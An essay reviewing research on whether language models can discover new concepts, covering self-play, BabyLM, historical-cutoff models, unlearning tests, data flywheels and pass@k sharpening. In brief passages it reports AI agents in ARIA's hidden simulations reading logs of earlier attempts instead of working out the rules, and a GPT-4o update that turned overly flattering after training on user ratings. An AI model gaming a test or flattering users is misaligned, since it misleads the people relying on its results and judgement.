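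*Stratagem* (2026) reports a similar effect in text. A model plays games against itself, and the training gives extra weight to reasoning that looks useful outside the game. Training on several games beat training on a single game on six of nine tests, while a single well-chosen game did better on the other three. The largest reported gain from using several games was 6.7 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The researchers also compared their method with SPIRAL, an earlier kind of self-play, starting from a model already trained to follow instructions. Their method gained 6.6 points on the AIME, 1.56 on a set of hard science questions and 0.3 on writing code.

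The AIME has thirty problems a year, so a gain of 6.7 points is two problems. The coding gain is less than one problem out of 164. Gains of this size are worth having, but they fall far short of a general ability to think.

Snake has no trigonometry in it, so the model must have learned its trigonometry in pretraining. The games presumably taught it to use what it knew more carefully, perhaps by planning a few steps ahead or checking an answer before giving it. That fits Arnold's view that models had the tools but used them badly, since practice on simple games helped them use those tools better in another setting. Benson-Tilsen can accept all these results, because every test has known answers that a model can reach with concepts it already has. The drop in coding is harder to reconcile with Arnold's view, which requires a habit of good thinking that works everywhere, because some of what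 these models learned was evidently specific to mathematics.

### A child's ration of words

The two sides disagree most directly about sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. *Baby Scale* (2026) estimates that children receive between 10 million and 100 million words in early development, while many current models receive 1 trillion to 10 trillion, or ten thousand to a million times as many.

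*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats every such comparison as a rough illustration, because web pages are unlike speech to a child, and a child can also see, touch and answer back. The model has also learned far more than the child, such as contract law and Portuguese. A fairer test is to train a machine on only as much language as a child gets and see what it learns.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, does this. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Demski says reading about it changed his mind about whether needing so much data was a basic flaw of these systems. With some changes to the design and more passes over the same text, entrants had reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, whose writing he compares to a middle-school pupil's. He expects the large laboratories to adopt similar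 methods as they run short of text. Benson-Tilsen asked in reply whether Demski was saying that a model trained this way does much worse.

The results since then partly support each of them. In one standard test, a model is given pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and scored on how often it rates the correct one as more probable. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best model scores 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group of people voting together scores 96%. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries do about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. So Demski is right that a model can learn most of English grammar without a trillion words.

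The small models do much worse on a test described by Bazin and colleagues. It covers the constructions that linguists find most puzzling in children, such as turning "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question. A model trained on 10 million words got 65% on the whole test, where guessing gets 50%. On the questions, models barely beat guessing, and training on 50 million words instead of 10 million made no difference. Children can form such questions by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words once, whereas models in the competition usually go through their text up to ten times. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first competition that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet by any mechanism that resembles a child's.

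The organisers wanted to test each model by showing it a few examples of a task and having it continue the pattern, as people do with ChatGPT. They found that models trained on so little text couldn't do this reliably. This may be the most telling result for novel thinking, because large models pick up unfamiliar ideas within a conversation by the same method. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 25 to 50 times the competition's larger allowance. So a model trained on as much language as a child receives can learn much of the grammar and still lack the quick learning that a child uses all day.

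Progress in the competition has also slowed. In 2025 the best new entry in the 100-million-word category scored 58.4 on the organisers' language tasks, while the best version of the previous year's winner scored 63.0.

### Possible reasons for the gap

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank listed three possible reasons children need less language data than the models do. Children may start with some conceptual knowledge. They connect words with what they see and do. They also learn from people who respond to them.

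BabyLM has since tried versions of the last two. It gave entrants 2.9 million captioned images, and later let them train a model through exchanges with a larger "teacher" model. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry with images beat the organisers' own models, and that no entry with a teacher beat the best models trained on text alone. The organisers have dropped both as separate categories, partly because so few people entered.

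This result counts against the idea that pictures will supply what text lacks, but the test was weak. Only one team entered the image category in 2025, and the organisers admit that the ready-made image data they supplied may have held models back. Outside the competition, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlacil (2025), in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, beat the earlier image models, though they too found that models trained with images do worse on tests of language alone. Captioned photographs also don't let a model act and see what happens, as a child can by dropping a spoon. But children who are born blind learn to talk, so sight can't be the whole explanation.

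In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), Frank found that children and language models differ in the shape of their learning curves as well as in how fast they learn. He used parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power *κ*. If every hour of listening counted equally, *κ* would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. He estimated *κ* at between 10.6 and 13.3, and at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

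A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day. Frank then trained models with GPT-2's design on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. *κ* stayed near 1 for these models. Each new stretch of text removed about the same proportion of the remaining error, as expected from the scaling formula.

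This is the best evidence so far that the gap is about more than quantity. If children's learning speeds up because they use what they know to learn the next thing, they are doing something close to what Benson-Tilsen describes, where each round of concepts becomes material for another. But Frank's data can't separate this from ordinary growth, because children's memory and how fast they recognise words also improve a lot before age three. He also tested only small models with standard pretraining. He notes that bigger models do come to learn quickly from a few examples, after training on vastly more words than a child hears, so perhaps models speed up too, but much later.

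Some people argue that the gap is smaller than it looks, because a child can replay a memory many times and each replay might count as more data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* quotes the reply that people lost in a memory have stopped paying attention to the world. On that view, replay replaces new data. Either way, developers can also let a model reread its text, as BabyLM entrants do.

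### How far size and computing power can make up for data

Demski's second argument is that larger models learn more from each example. He compares today's models to a parrot trained on the whole internet. The parrot might recite textbooks well but generalise poorly because its brain is small, and a bigger brain might fix this.

Under the 2022 formula, he is right about the direction, but the gain is modest. The formula has separate terms for model size and data, so a bigger model can remove the first but does not change the second. An infinitely large model would reach Chinchilla's loss with about 320 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. That is a 4.4-fold reduction, while the gap with children is at least ten-thousand-fold.

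The formula describes standard training, though, and better methods can beat it. Kim and colleagues tested how well models could perform when trained on only 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. With the usual methods, bigger models and more passes over the text eventually made results worse, because the models began to memorise. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers fixed this by penalising large weights about thirty times more heavily than usual. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined models. The gain was larger on mathematical text, where averaging models trained on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion. In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a group of models trained on 100 million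 tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion.

A theory that Kim and colleagues cite may explain why the averaging works. When several features of the data would each be enough for the task, a single model tends to learn only one of them, and separately trained models learn different ones. This seems similar to Benson-Tilsen's partial concepts, and it suggests that spending more on training can make them somewhat less partial. But savings of five- or tenfold are well short of the several hundredfold that he asked for.

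### When wasteful learning is good enough

Demski and Arnold could accept all of this and still be right. A developer can train a model once and then run a million copies, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning. If the text exists and somebody can pay for the chips, it may not matter that the model needed ten thousand times as much text as a child. Developers also haven't finished scaling up training. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay in early 2025, Vladimir Nesov estimated that the biggest training systems of 2028 would provide about 2,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4.

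Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* makes the bolder argument that AI might first become superhuman at AI research, which it can practise inside a data centre, and then invent a way of learning as efficient as a person's. Today's methods need huge amounts of data for every job, but the new one would need only a few months of messy real-world data. This could work if the better method combines known techniques in a clever way, because training experiments give a clear score fairly quickly. Kim and colleagues found gains of this kind. But if the method requires a new idea about what learning is, the plan assumes that AI is already capable of the novel thinking in dispute. Benson-Tilsen thinks it does require such ideas, and that most researchers never have one.

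Plentiful data also wouldn't help if the useful data didn't exist. Most text is about things people already understand, and text is scarcest where someone needs a new concept. The mathematician whose lemma depends on an undefined object can't give her model a thousand books about that object, so the model has to learn from what it finds out during its own attempts. In mathematics it can make many attempts and a proof checker can sort them, so it may succeed even if nearly all of them fail. Where each new fact takes a year in a laboratory, it has to learn from a few examples, as Mendeleev did from the 63 elements known at the time.

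## Tests that withhold a concept and see whether a model finds it

In the comments on his essay, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training text while leaving in ordinary momentum and rotation. He would be surprised and impressed if the model could then answer questions about angular momentum, given some examples and time to think. He was replying to someone who had asked whether it would impress him if a model learned an unfamiliar concept from a few examples. He said that depended on the concept. A model could probably work out the rule "red and smaller than a microwave" from lists of things that do and don't fit it, then sort new items, but he wouldn't find that very impressive.

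Angular momentum measures how much an object is turning about a point. For an object at position **r** from the point, with momentum **p** (its mass times its velocity), it is the cross product **r** × **p**. Its size is the distance to the point multiplied by the sideways part of the momentum. Angular momentum stays constant as long as every force on the object acts directly towards or away from the point. So if someone whirling a weight on a string pulls the string in to half its length, the weight moves twice as fast.

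The proof takes one line. The rate of change of **r** × **p** is **v** × **p** + **r** × **F**, where **v** is the velocity and **F** the force. Both terms are zero, because the cross product of two arrows along the same line is zero. Nearly all the difficulty is in thinking to write down **r** × **p**.

Another commenter expected a near-future reasoning model to manage this. Given several problems where angular momentum helps, the model would find that **r** × **p** kept turning up, and could then answer questions about it. Later problem sets could lead it to the sum or integral of the same quantity. The commenter admitted having no real evidence for this. The model would also get a lot of help, because somebody who already has the concept must pick the problems.

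Benson-Tilsen replied that his example was badly underspecified. When he looked up the history, he couldn't say what to delete. Ideas whose definitions use angular momentum would presumably have to be deleted, but he wasn't sure about the cross product. Physicists had worked on angular momentum in great detail well before anyone developed the cross product explicitly. He didn't know what it would imply about new concepts if a model failed without the cross product.

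The cross product may be the easier case. For motion in a plane, **r** × **p** is just *xp*<sub>y</sub> − *yp*<sub>x</sub>, which a model could write without special notation. Kepler's second law is harder to deal with. It says that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the area swept per second is the size of **r** × **p** divided by twice the planet's mass. Leaving the law in the training text therefore gives the model the conservation of angular momentum in another form, but taking it out means removing a good part of astronomy too.

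### Models that stop at a date

Cutting off all text after a certain date avoids most of these decisions. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for known scientific breakthroughs in general. It also lets the system ask for experiments, as long as scientists of the period could have carried them out.

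*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 produces convincing period text, and concluded that only training from scratch on old text is guaranteed to keep later ideas out. Several groups have now trained models this way. The table compares three of these models, using results that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, who built TypewriterLM, reported in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

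| Model | Text ends | Weights | Tokens of text | Recall of events before cutoff | Recall of events after cutoff | Harder school science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

The recall figures are for models further trained to hold a conversation. An answer counts as correct if it adds true information about the event, even if it gets the year wrong. The science figures are for the models before that training. The science questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

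Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running Hassabis's test. He trained GPT-1900, gave it further training on old physics texts, and then used reinforcement learning to encourage discovery. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese report on *Nature*'s coverage of these projects, describes the resulting model, which Hla called Machina Mirabilis. Hla told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal and the energy of each electron depends on the light's colour rather than its brightness. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light arrives in separate packets. The model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is quite close to Einstein's explanation. But it usually failed, and much of what it wrote imitated the style of old physics books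 without making sense.

Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift, who can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. This was one of the main ideas behind general relativity, so the model started with part of the new concept and still made no progress. But the model does no better than guessing on harder school science questions, so it probably would have failed on a well-understood problem of similar difficulty too. That means it isn't a useful test of whether machines can repeat Einstein's work.

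*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests using later inventions, including the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 account of a computing machine, to test models trained on old text. Levine and colleagues report a more modest test. They showed models trained on text from before 1931 some examples of programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of what an inverse is. The models improved slowly but steadily with size, but still did far worse than models trained on the web.

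Part of this weakness comes from the data, because software makes many mistakes when it reads old books from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Some of the school science questions also use language that would be unfamiliar to a model trained on text up to 1900. But these models are weak even on the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

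### How later knowledge gets in

Training text selected by a cutoff date can also include later writing. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with signs of later writing, but talkie still learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and something about the United Nations. TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a library record that gave a long-running series the date of its first volume, so later volumes passed the date filter.

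The low figures for events after the cutoff are only partly reassuring, because a model can recall only some of what was in its training text. TypewriterLM recalls about a fifth of events from before its cutoff and 0.6% of later ones. If it recalls leaked events as well as earlier ones, about 3% of later events reached its training text. The real share could easily be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall.

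Another check measures a model's surprise at descriptions of events from each year, using the same −log *p* penalty as in pretraining. Surprise should jump at the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model trained on classical Chinese, reports that surprise instead rose gradually, starting before the cutoff, because most of the court chronicles in the training data ended in 1820. Surprise also rose in models of older text that had no cutoff at 1840. This method can show that a model has read less about later years, but it can't rule out a few revealing pages in the training data.

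Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of list-based web articles after this training. GPT-1900 learned from answers written freely by a modern model, which makes its remark about pulses of light harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word in TypewriterLM's example answers, apart from common function words, to come from the historical passage the answer was based on.

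### What rediscovering relativity would show

Even with perfect filtering, the training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff could include some of Einstein's work on general relativity. He published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. The model would still have to find the equations, which Einstein didn't complete until late 1915, but it could check them against an unexplained drift of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit. An earlier cutoff would make the test harder and more relevant to Benson-Tilsen's question.

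The origins of special relativity are even more spread out. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) describes how concise German publications had restated central parts of Lorentz's theory before Einstein submitted his paper in 1905. A review of Lorentz's work appeared that February, and some of these publications were available in Bern, where Einstein worked. Einstein's results agreed with Lorentz's formulas but did not require a separate hypothesis that moving objects contract. A model trained only on text available by early 1905 could therefore produce the right formulas without having the new concept of time, and a test that checked only the formulas would wrongly pass it.

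*On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) goes further by basing a version of the theory on reasoning that people could have used in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If the theory follows from ideas that old, Benson-Tilsen could call much of it algebraic. But nobody put the argument together at the time, so either some concept was missing, which would favor Benson-Tilsen's view, or the search was extremely hard, which would favor Arnold's. The derivation can't show which explanation is right, because it was written by someone who already knew the answer.

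In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy distinguishes between the jump from experience to a theory's starting assumptions and the deductions that follow. He accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it is structurally incapable of coming up with them. Einstein had too little experimental data to have generalised from it. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms, but doubts that they can invent a cause that nobody has described.

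The history supports him about the scarcity of data, but it doesn't show what language models can't do. To show that, he would need a capable model that had never read about relativity, and the existing models that meet that condition are much too weak. Zhang also reports an experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a specialised model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the systems but came up with a different, faulty law of gravity for each. This looks very much like what Benson-Tilsen means by partial concepts, although a specialised model lacks a language model's knowledge of physics and its ability to reason in words.

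### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning, which changes a finished model's weights to remove a piece of knowledge, would let researchers start with a much stronger model. Developers usually want it for privacy, copyright or safety, but Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using it to test discovery. The researcher makes the model forget a theorem, along with its paraphrases, the lemmas that lead to it and other routes to the same answer. Yang calls this collection the theorem's "forget-closure". The model then has to prove the theorem again using only the permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker such as Lean judges the result. Yang suggests a similar test in which the model forgets an efficient method for finding a word in a long text, and hidden test cases check the program it writes.

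This is a proposal without experimental results, and it has the same problem as the angular momentum example. The theorem follows from the axioms, so the researcher has to stop deleting somewhere. If they stop too early, the model can put the theorem together from remembered lemmas. If they delete too much, they may damage the reasoning the model needs, and a failure would be hard to interpret. Yang would test the model on unrelated subjects to catch general damage, but those tests could miss damage to the relevant branch of mathematics.

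Models can also retain material they appear to have forgotten. Yang cites work in which a little extra training or a suitable prompt brought such material back. He would look for traces of it inside the network and try to revive it before the test. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a simpler method that leaves the model's memory unchanged. It rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and asks models to solve them. A model could still recognise the problem without those terms.

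### Connecting the dots

The Python experiment that Abram Demski cited against Benson-Tilsen also withholds a concept, although on a much smaller scale. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on simple functions such as *x* + 14, 1.75*x* and 3*x* + 2. The model could write the code for a function, reverse it or combine it with another, without seeing examples in the prompt or writing out any reasoning. Another of the paper's five tasks used facts about an unnamed city. The model could tell that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased.

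Later work found that models can describe habits they picked up in training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to choose the risky option called itself risky in some circumstances. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research in which models learned more from a source when other training examples agreed with that source.

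A commenter on *Connecting the Dots* made a more detailed case for Benson-Tilsen's objection that such training only attaches a label. GPT-4 can discuss the function *x* − 176 when asked, even if the function wasn't in its training data. The model must therefore already be able to represent the function, and further training only has to link a new name to that representation. The same is true of Paris, biased coins and taking risks.

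As far as new concepts go, the objection holds for all these results, but it is a little unfair to the function experiment, because nobody gave the model a list of functions to choose from. Training had to find one that fitted, which is a small example of the search Arnold has in mind. The model could then reverse the function and combine it with others, which is some of what people do with a concept. But each function uses at most two operations, and Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures. A concept like angular momentum would have to be built from more parts than anything they tested.

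The results also make the angular momentum experiment harder to interpret. Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could piece together dangerous knowledge that developers had censored, and to some extent it can. A model trained without any mention of angular momentum might likewise reconstruct the idea from tables of planetary positions and gyroscope manuals. That would be a real achievement, but the model might give the same answers if it had copied the idea from one textbook page that the filtering missed.

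### A clean version of the experiment

A cutoff date is easy to define but leaves too little text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less capable than the models of late 2026. Removing one concept from modern text leaves plenty to learn from, but somebody has to decide what belongs to the concept.

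Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing a world whose rules have never appeared in print. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has tested AI agents in hidden simulations of this kind. When agents in early runs could see old logs, some tried to read about previous attempts instead of working out the rules. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which uses text games with made-up rules, reports that models which could state the rules also tended to play more efficiently, though the correlation was weaker than in people (0.54 compared with 0.85). Models also sometimes succeeded by reusing examples they had seen. But a rule a game designer makes up is likely to combine familiar ideas, like "red and smaller than a microwave", so success would not answer Benson-Tilsen.

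A convincing test would probably have to go back to removing real concepts from modern text. The developer could train two equally large models, one on the full text and one on the scrubbed text. The first would show how well such a model does when it has the concept. A third model, trained with an unrelated topic of similar size removed, would show how much losing that amount of text harms performance by itself. Before training, the researchers would need to publish what they planned to delete and what would count as success. If the scrubbed model succeeded, they would need to search its training text for anything that gave the answer away. They could remove dozens of unrelated concepts from the same model, which would spread the cost of training over many tests and make a single lucky result less important.

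The choice of test problems matters as much as the deletion. Problems that angular momentum solves should be mixed with many that it doesn't, so that the selection doesn't point to **r** × **p**. Some should also require the model to change the concept after finding it. Richard Feynman described a suitable problem. A disc that can turn freely has electric charges around its edge and a coil carrying a current near its centre. When the current stops, the disc begins to turn, although nothing outside has pushed it. Physicists explain this by including the angular momentum of the electric and magnetic fields, which **r** × **p** for the disc's moving parts leaves out. A model that had only found the formula might answer that the conservation law fails here. To pass, it would have to extend the concept to fields, and the researchers would have to keep Feynman's solution out of its training data.

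## How data flywheels work and what they can add

Developers build data flywheels so that each version of a model can solve problems the previous one couldn't, whereas withholding a concept tests what a finished model can find.

In each round, a model attempts a set of problems, the developer trains it on the attempts that pass the verifier, and the problems get harder. The main challenge is posing problems of the right difficulty, because a model learns little or nothing from problems it always solves or never solves.

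### Where the problems come from

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model pose all its own problems. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the output. The model writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to get the output. The system runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, since a program that behaves randomly has no single right answer. It then hides one of the three parts, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

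The solver gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. The reward for posing a problem is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, except that it is 0 if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves once earns 0.875 and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125, so the model does best by posing problems it can only just solve. Valid problems go into a store. When the model poses new problems, it sees a few from the store and an instruction to write something different. The store began with one program, which returns its input unchanged.

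This loop raised the average score of a code-specialised version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Its overall score was then 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. But the same loop raised the overall score of Llama 3.1, a model of about the same size, by only 3.2 points, compared with 10.2 for Qwen. Both models had the same verifier and the same freedom to pose problems, so much of the difference must come from what the models had learned in pretraining.

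In formal mathematics the verifier is excellent, but few problems are written in the formal language it works in. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes how Google DeepMind addressed this shortage for AlphaProof, a system that learns to write proofs in Lean. A language model translated about 1 million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements. Even a bad translation can be a useful training exercise, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as written. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Nature Asia (2025) reports as equal to a silver medallist's score.

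Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, built a loop in which a model practises on easier theorems related to ones it can't yet prove. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover and a set of 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate level. In each round the prover makes eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem still unproved, a second copy of the model writes an easier, related one for the prover to practise on. A third copy, the Guide, scores the easier theorem for relevance and clarity. In one case, for a theorem about side lengths whose proof has to consider different orderings of the sides, the second copy proposed a version that assumed one ordering.

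After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a model with 671 billion weights could in four attempts at each. But the small model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, so a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is fairer. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate the most theorems that ordinary training would ever prove, and their loop passed that number in fewer than 80 rounds. They estimated that the loop's own maximum was 7% higher than that of ordinary training.

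A company can use its customers' requests as training problems. When someone asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, the company can learn whether the assistant's edit passes the tests and whether the user keeps it. The company can then train the next model on these results, as makers of coding tools such as Cursor have done. Suppose the company gives a model +0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when they reject it and 0 when the model suggests nothing. A suggestion with a chance *p* of acceptance then has an expected reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training will therefore push the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

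Customers bring a wide variety of realistic tasks, including many that researchers would not have thought of. But they mostly ask for things they already know are possible, and their approval is a poor measure of quality. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model overly flattering. It later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

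### Creating abilities or sharpening them

All these loops make successful reasoning more likely. The model may be learning to do new things, or it may only be doing more reliably what it could already do occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. To distinguish the two, they give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training and count the problems it solves at least once.

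The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* that failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* attempts chosen at random all failed.

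Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two problems. Before training, 2 attempts succeed on the first problem and 1 on the second. After training, 60 succeed on the first and none on the second. The table gives the average over both problems.

| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 62.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% |

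The trained model is better for someone who wants one quick answer, because it is twenty times as likely to be right, but the untrained one is better for someone who can make 39 or more attempts and recognise a correct answer. With only two problems, this difference could easily be luck. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has more than a one-in-three chance of failing a hundred times in a row, so real experiments average over many problems.

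Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but their base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In the researchers' own training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could, and they assigned fairly high probability to the trained versions' solutions.

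Lucky guesses could explain this. Answers in the AIME, which many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have about a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base models' successful attempts at the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model had solved in a set of school arithmetic problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming problems, where a program has to pass many tests and guessing hardly ever works.

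*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) repeated the test on models from *Absolute Zero*. The base models again did better when given many attempts, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Training models on problems they posed themselves perhaps preserved more of their range than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but it didn't extend that range.

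More recent work has looked at agents. Few web pages show anyone using software tools over many steps, so this seemed a good place for training to add something new. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three sets of tasks. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the base model gained more from extra attempts, up to 128 per task. The clearest case was a Gemma model with 31 billion weights shopping in a simulated online store. The finished version succeeded on every attempt at 26% of tasks, while the base model did so on none. But the finished version also failed every attempt at 44% of tasks, compared with 12.4% for the base model.

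These results probably overstate the loss for the best current systems. Oh and colleagues mostly switched off the finished models' "thinking mode", the long written reasoning that reinforcement learning does most to improve. They also gave the base models extra software to help them call tools. The finished models had also received other kinds of training, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the narrowing.

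Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied what training adds within a single solution. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, raised the success rate to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" alone recovered about a third of the gain. In one problem, the base model overlooked an overlap between two families of solutions, and the trained model's choices led it to check for one.

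This is close to what Arnold described in early 2025. The base model could do nearly all the work but made poor decisions at a few important points. Using the base model's first choices at the same points raised the success rate to only 14.7%, so the trained model's decisions weren't simply those choices. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so at least some of the loss of range is avoidable.

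### When sharpening adds up to something new

Chae and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that this kind of training can't reach solutions the base model gives zero probability. This limit rules out very little for an ordinary language model, which gives every sequence of tokens some probability. Yue and colleagues admit that even typing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct proof, so in practice it matters how small the probability is.

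Suppose a proof needs ten good decisions and the model has a 1% chance of making each one. It will find the proof about once in 10^20 attempts, so in practice it never will. If it can practise each decision separately on easier problems until it gets each right half the time, it will find the proof about once in a thousand attempts. Each improvement only sharpens something the model could already do, but together they let it prove something that was previously out of reach in any realistic number of attempts. This works only if there are easier problems that exercise each decision, and if the model already makes each decision correctly some of the time.

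Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed something like this in a setting where they could check every step. They pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a". They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final letter. The harder problems needed more steps than would fit in the space allowed, so the model had to find shortcuts. It began to turn "bae" directly into "a", combining the two rules in a single step that had never appeared in pretraining.

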